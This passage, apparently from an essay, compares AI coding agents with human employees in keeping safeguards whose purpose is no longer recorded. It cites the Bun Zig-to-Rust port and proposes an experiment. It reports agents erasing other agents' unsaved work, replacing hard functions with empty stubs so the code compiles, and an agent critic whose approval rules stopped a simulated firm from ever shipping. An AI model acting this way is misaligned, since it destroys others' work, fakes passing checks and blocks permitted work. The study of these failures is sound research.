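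Sorting search results by date makes current information easier to find, but it doesn't always improve a model's answers. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored successive versions of facts that had changed, such as an athlete's team, and then asked for the current one. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first about 93% of the time. But the old version stayed in the results, and one of the two models that read them answered worse after the sorting.

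Overwriting the old version avoids this if the software can tell that two statements are about the same fact. With exact name matching, overwriting put the current version first 97% of the time when every statement repeated the full name, but 17% of the time when later statements used short forms such as a surname. Overwriting an old decision may also delete the reason for a safeguard that is still in use.

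People also act on outdated notes, and neither study tested human newcomers on the same questions. The experiments therefore show that agents have this weakness, but not whether it is worse in agents than in employees.

### A model upgrade compared with a reorganization

When a firm replaces the model behind its agents, every agent changes on the same day, much as a reorganization changes many jobs at once. The rules stay the same, but the new model may interpret them differently, as the coding agents in Dhuri's experiment did.

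In other respects this comparison is the weakest. A reorganization can separate people who used to share what they knew, as at Longford, whereas an upgrade leaves every file in place and usually brings more skill. A firm can also compare the old and new models side by side for a month, or go back to the old one while its supplier still offers it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi points out that there is no signal when an upgrade has made a rule obsolete, a problem with no close parallel in firms. This applies mainly to rules about an agent's habits, such as using rash commands. Documents will go out of date as the files around them change, whichever model reads them.

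### What agents can do that employees can't

A firm can save the session in which an agent learned why a check exists and reopen it whenever someone proposes removing the check, which it can't do with an experienced engineer's memory. This weakens the argument for keeping people, although the saved session won't include later changes to the system. An agent can also read a project's complete history, which helps if the history records why the check exists.

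The speed of AI agents, however, adds to the risk. The accidents that Kletz described took ten years or more to recur. An agent that starts a new session every few hours could go through as many changes of memory in a week as a department does in a generation. It can also make dozens of changes before the first one does visible harm.

The most important difference may be that copies of an agent can all make the same misjudgment. Suppose 100 firms have a similar unexplained delay in their payment software, and each maintainer has a 5% chance of wrongly deleting it. If the maintainers are people who judge independently, about five firms lose the delay, and the other 95 can learn from their failures. If all 100 firms use the same model and it reasons identically in each, there is a 95% chance that no firm loses the delay and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average number of losses is the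 same, but in the second case the failure could affect every firm's customers at once and leave no unaffected firm to learn from. Asking a second copy of the model to review the change would add little protection. Real agents fall between these extremes because their instructions and surrounding code differ.

Some organizational habits do seem to appear in groups of agents. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models play all the roles in a simulated company that had to reinvent itself in nine periods between 1990 and 2040. The agents often identified the coming technology in company memos, but the board chose something close to what the company already owned. Management researchers have long described this pattern in real firms. In one of the four runs, an internal critic set numerical conditions that every project had to meet before the company would build software. The company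 spent fifty simulated years on small manual trials and never made a product, yet it received the highest scores for the periods that the judge could compare with history.

That run is a warning about strict approval rules, particularly if nobody measures what the firm loses by refusing approval. But the four runs differed in several ways at once, and the same model played the company and judged it. The models' training data also probably included many accounts of how companies fail, so the models may have been imitating that pattern.

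To find out which results carry over from people to agents, researchers could have teams of each maintain the same system with the same records and lose members at the same points. Departing members would overlap with their replacements in some teams but not in others. If overlap helped people but added nothing for agents that had good notes, apprenticeship would not be worth copying for agents. The most useful measure would be the share of departing members' reasons that each team keeps.

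### The Bun port and what its tests could check

Some people expect the whole problem to shrink as models improve. Their best evidence is the conversion of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5, up to 64 at once, converted 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. The work cost about $165,000. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The new version became the official release in August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026).

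The result looks far better than in the shopping-mall migration, where an earlier model reproduced 70% of the old system's rules and operations. But Bun also had far better protection. Its tests made more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems, and they were written in TypeScript, so they worked the same way whichever language Bun used. The agents' code had to pass all of them, and Sumner confirmed that nobody had skipped or deleted any. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others saw only the change and had instructions to find faults in it.

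The agents also needed limits. A few minutes into the main run, some began using commands that set aside or erased other agents' unsaved work, so Sumner forbade those commands. When told to make the code compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Some of Bun's stress tests use up a machine's memory or network connections. Sumner writes that asking was not enough to contain them, so the operating system enforced the limits.

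The tests still missed 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, the old Zig code had put a necessary step inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig always ran the step, but Rust leaves the almost identical assertion out of the version that users receive, so the step disappeared and automatic reloading broke for some projects. In another, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

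The same change exposed an old bug that could make Bun write past the end of a block of memory. The Zig version had shipped without bounds checks on macOS and Linux. The Rust version had them, so it stopped with an error instead of corrupting memory. The port had added a safeguard that caught a bug nobody had known about, as the second view recommends.

Liu (2026) objects that a test suite confirms only known behavior on known paths, and that no human has read all of the new code, though Sumner read much of it beside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a similar project needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. The Bun port therefore shows how much capable agents can do when a firm already has the protections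 that the second and fourth views call for, but not how they would do without them.

### Reasons that left no trace

A better model can infer more from the same code, but as Gholinejad puts it, "It cannot infer a decision that left no trace". An agent that correctly infers an old decision may still have no way to detect that the firm has since reversed it.

How much this matters depends on what kind of reason the firm has lost. An agent could rediscover the reason for the five-second wait by testing the real processor. But suppose the firm promised one customer, in a phone call years ago, never to issue refunds above $500 without calling first. The agent can't recover that promise by reasoning about the code. It can only recognize that an odd rule might have such an origin, and ask somebody.

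As agents became more capable, fewer safeguards would then need protection from them, but some still would. Suppose there are 100 safeguards, 80 that an agent could understand by investigating and 20 that depend on unrecorded decisions. An agent that wrongly removes 10% of each kind removes 10 in total. If a better model makes a tenth as many mistakes with the first kind and just as many with the second, it wrongly removes 2.8 on average, and about 70% of those come from the 20 it could not have understood. A model that had also learned when to ask would make even fewer mistakes, as long as someone who could answer was still there.

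Other evidence on whether capability can replace protection is also mixed. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, a newer model avoided some mistakes that old rules had guarded against, but in Chakrabarti's experiment the stronger model accumulated more unnecessary instructions. Better models will probably also make more changes, so people could review a smaller share of them. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare several generations of models on safeguards whose reasons can be recovered and on safeguards whose reasons can't.

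### An experiment that could decide

One large experiment could address all three disagreements. Researchers would build several working business systems, such as a payment service and a purchasing system, and connect them to simulated customers and suppliers. Each system would contain about 60 planted safeguards whose purposes only the researchers knew. Forty would prevent a real harm in the simulation. The other 20 would guard against dangers that had already ended or would end during the experiment.

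Some of the 40 safeguards would have purposes that a good engineer could work out, and others would come from arbitrary promises or policies. The researchers would randomly choose which safeguards came with a written reason and which had a check enforced in code. The table shows the results expected if the first two views are right.

| Protection | Needed safeguards removed | Useless safeguards kept |
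|---|---|---|
| Neither | Many | Some |
| Written reason | Few | Few |
| Check enforced in code | Few | Many |
| Both | Fewest | Few |

Before the experiment began, the researchers would have to prove that each safeguard did what they thought. They would remove each one, stage the danger and confirm that harm followed only where they expected it. *Cortex* (2026), a system that tests whether an agent's rules are worth keeping, similarly accepts a task only if the task's check fails on the broken code and passes once the known fix is in place. The researchers could take realistic examples of useless code from *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026), which collected logging code that developers had removed from real projects and sorted it by the reason for removal.

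Human teams and agents running older and newer models would then maintain copies of these systems for several months. The teams and agents would get ordinary requests to add features, cut costs, speed things up and tidy the code. At fixed points, some team members would leave and the agents' sessions would end, some with a careful handover and some without. In some copies, a named owner would have to approve removals. Scoring would depend on whether each safeguard still worked when the danger arose, because a check can stay in the code when nothing uses it any more. Yuan and colleagues already score agents on what they break and how much obsolete code they delete, but their tasks are single cleanups with no human comparison.

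Wrongly removing a check and needlessly keeping one should not count equally. With the figures used earlier, and a danger that arises once in 100 years, wrongly removing one check costs $50,000 a year on average, as much as needlessly keeping 25. A maintainer who removed nothing would never make the first error but would keep every unnecessary check, so the researchers would need to report the number of each error as well as the total cost.

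To detect a fall in wrongful removals from 10% to 5% with the usual standards of evidence, the experiment would need about 430 safeguards that are still needed under each form of protection. If every system contained ten such safeguards under each form, that would mean 43 copies of the system for each kind of maintainer, and more if one maintainer's mistakes tend to occur together. Agents could maintain that many copies fairly cheaply, but 43 human teams working for months would cost millions of dollars. A smaller number of human teams could still reveal large differences.

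An experiment lasting several months can't reproduce thirty years without incident, and the researchers would have to make rare dangers more frequent for any to appear. People or agents who met many odd checks might also guess the experiment's purpose and become unusually careful. Mixing the planted safeguards with a system's ordinary clutter would make them harder to spot.
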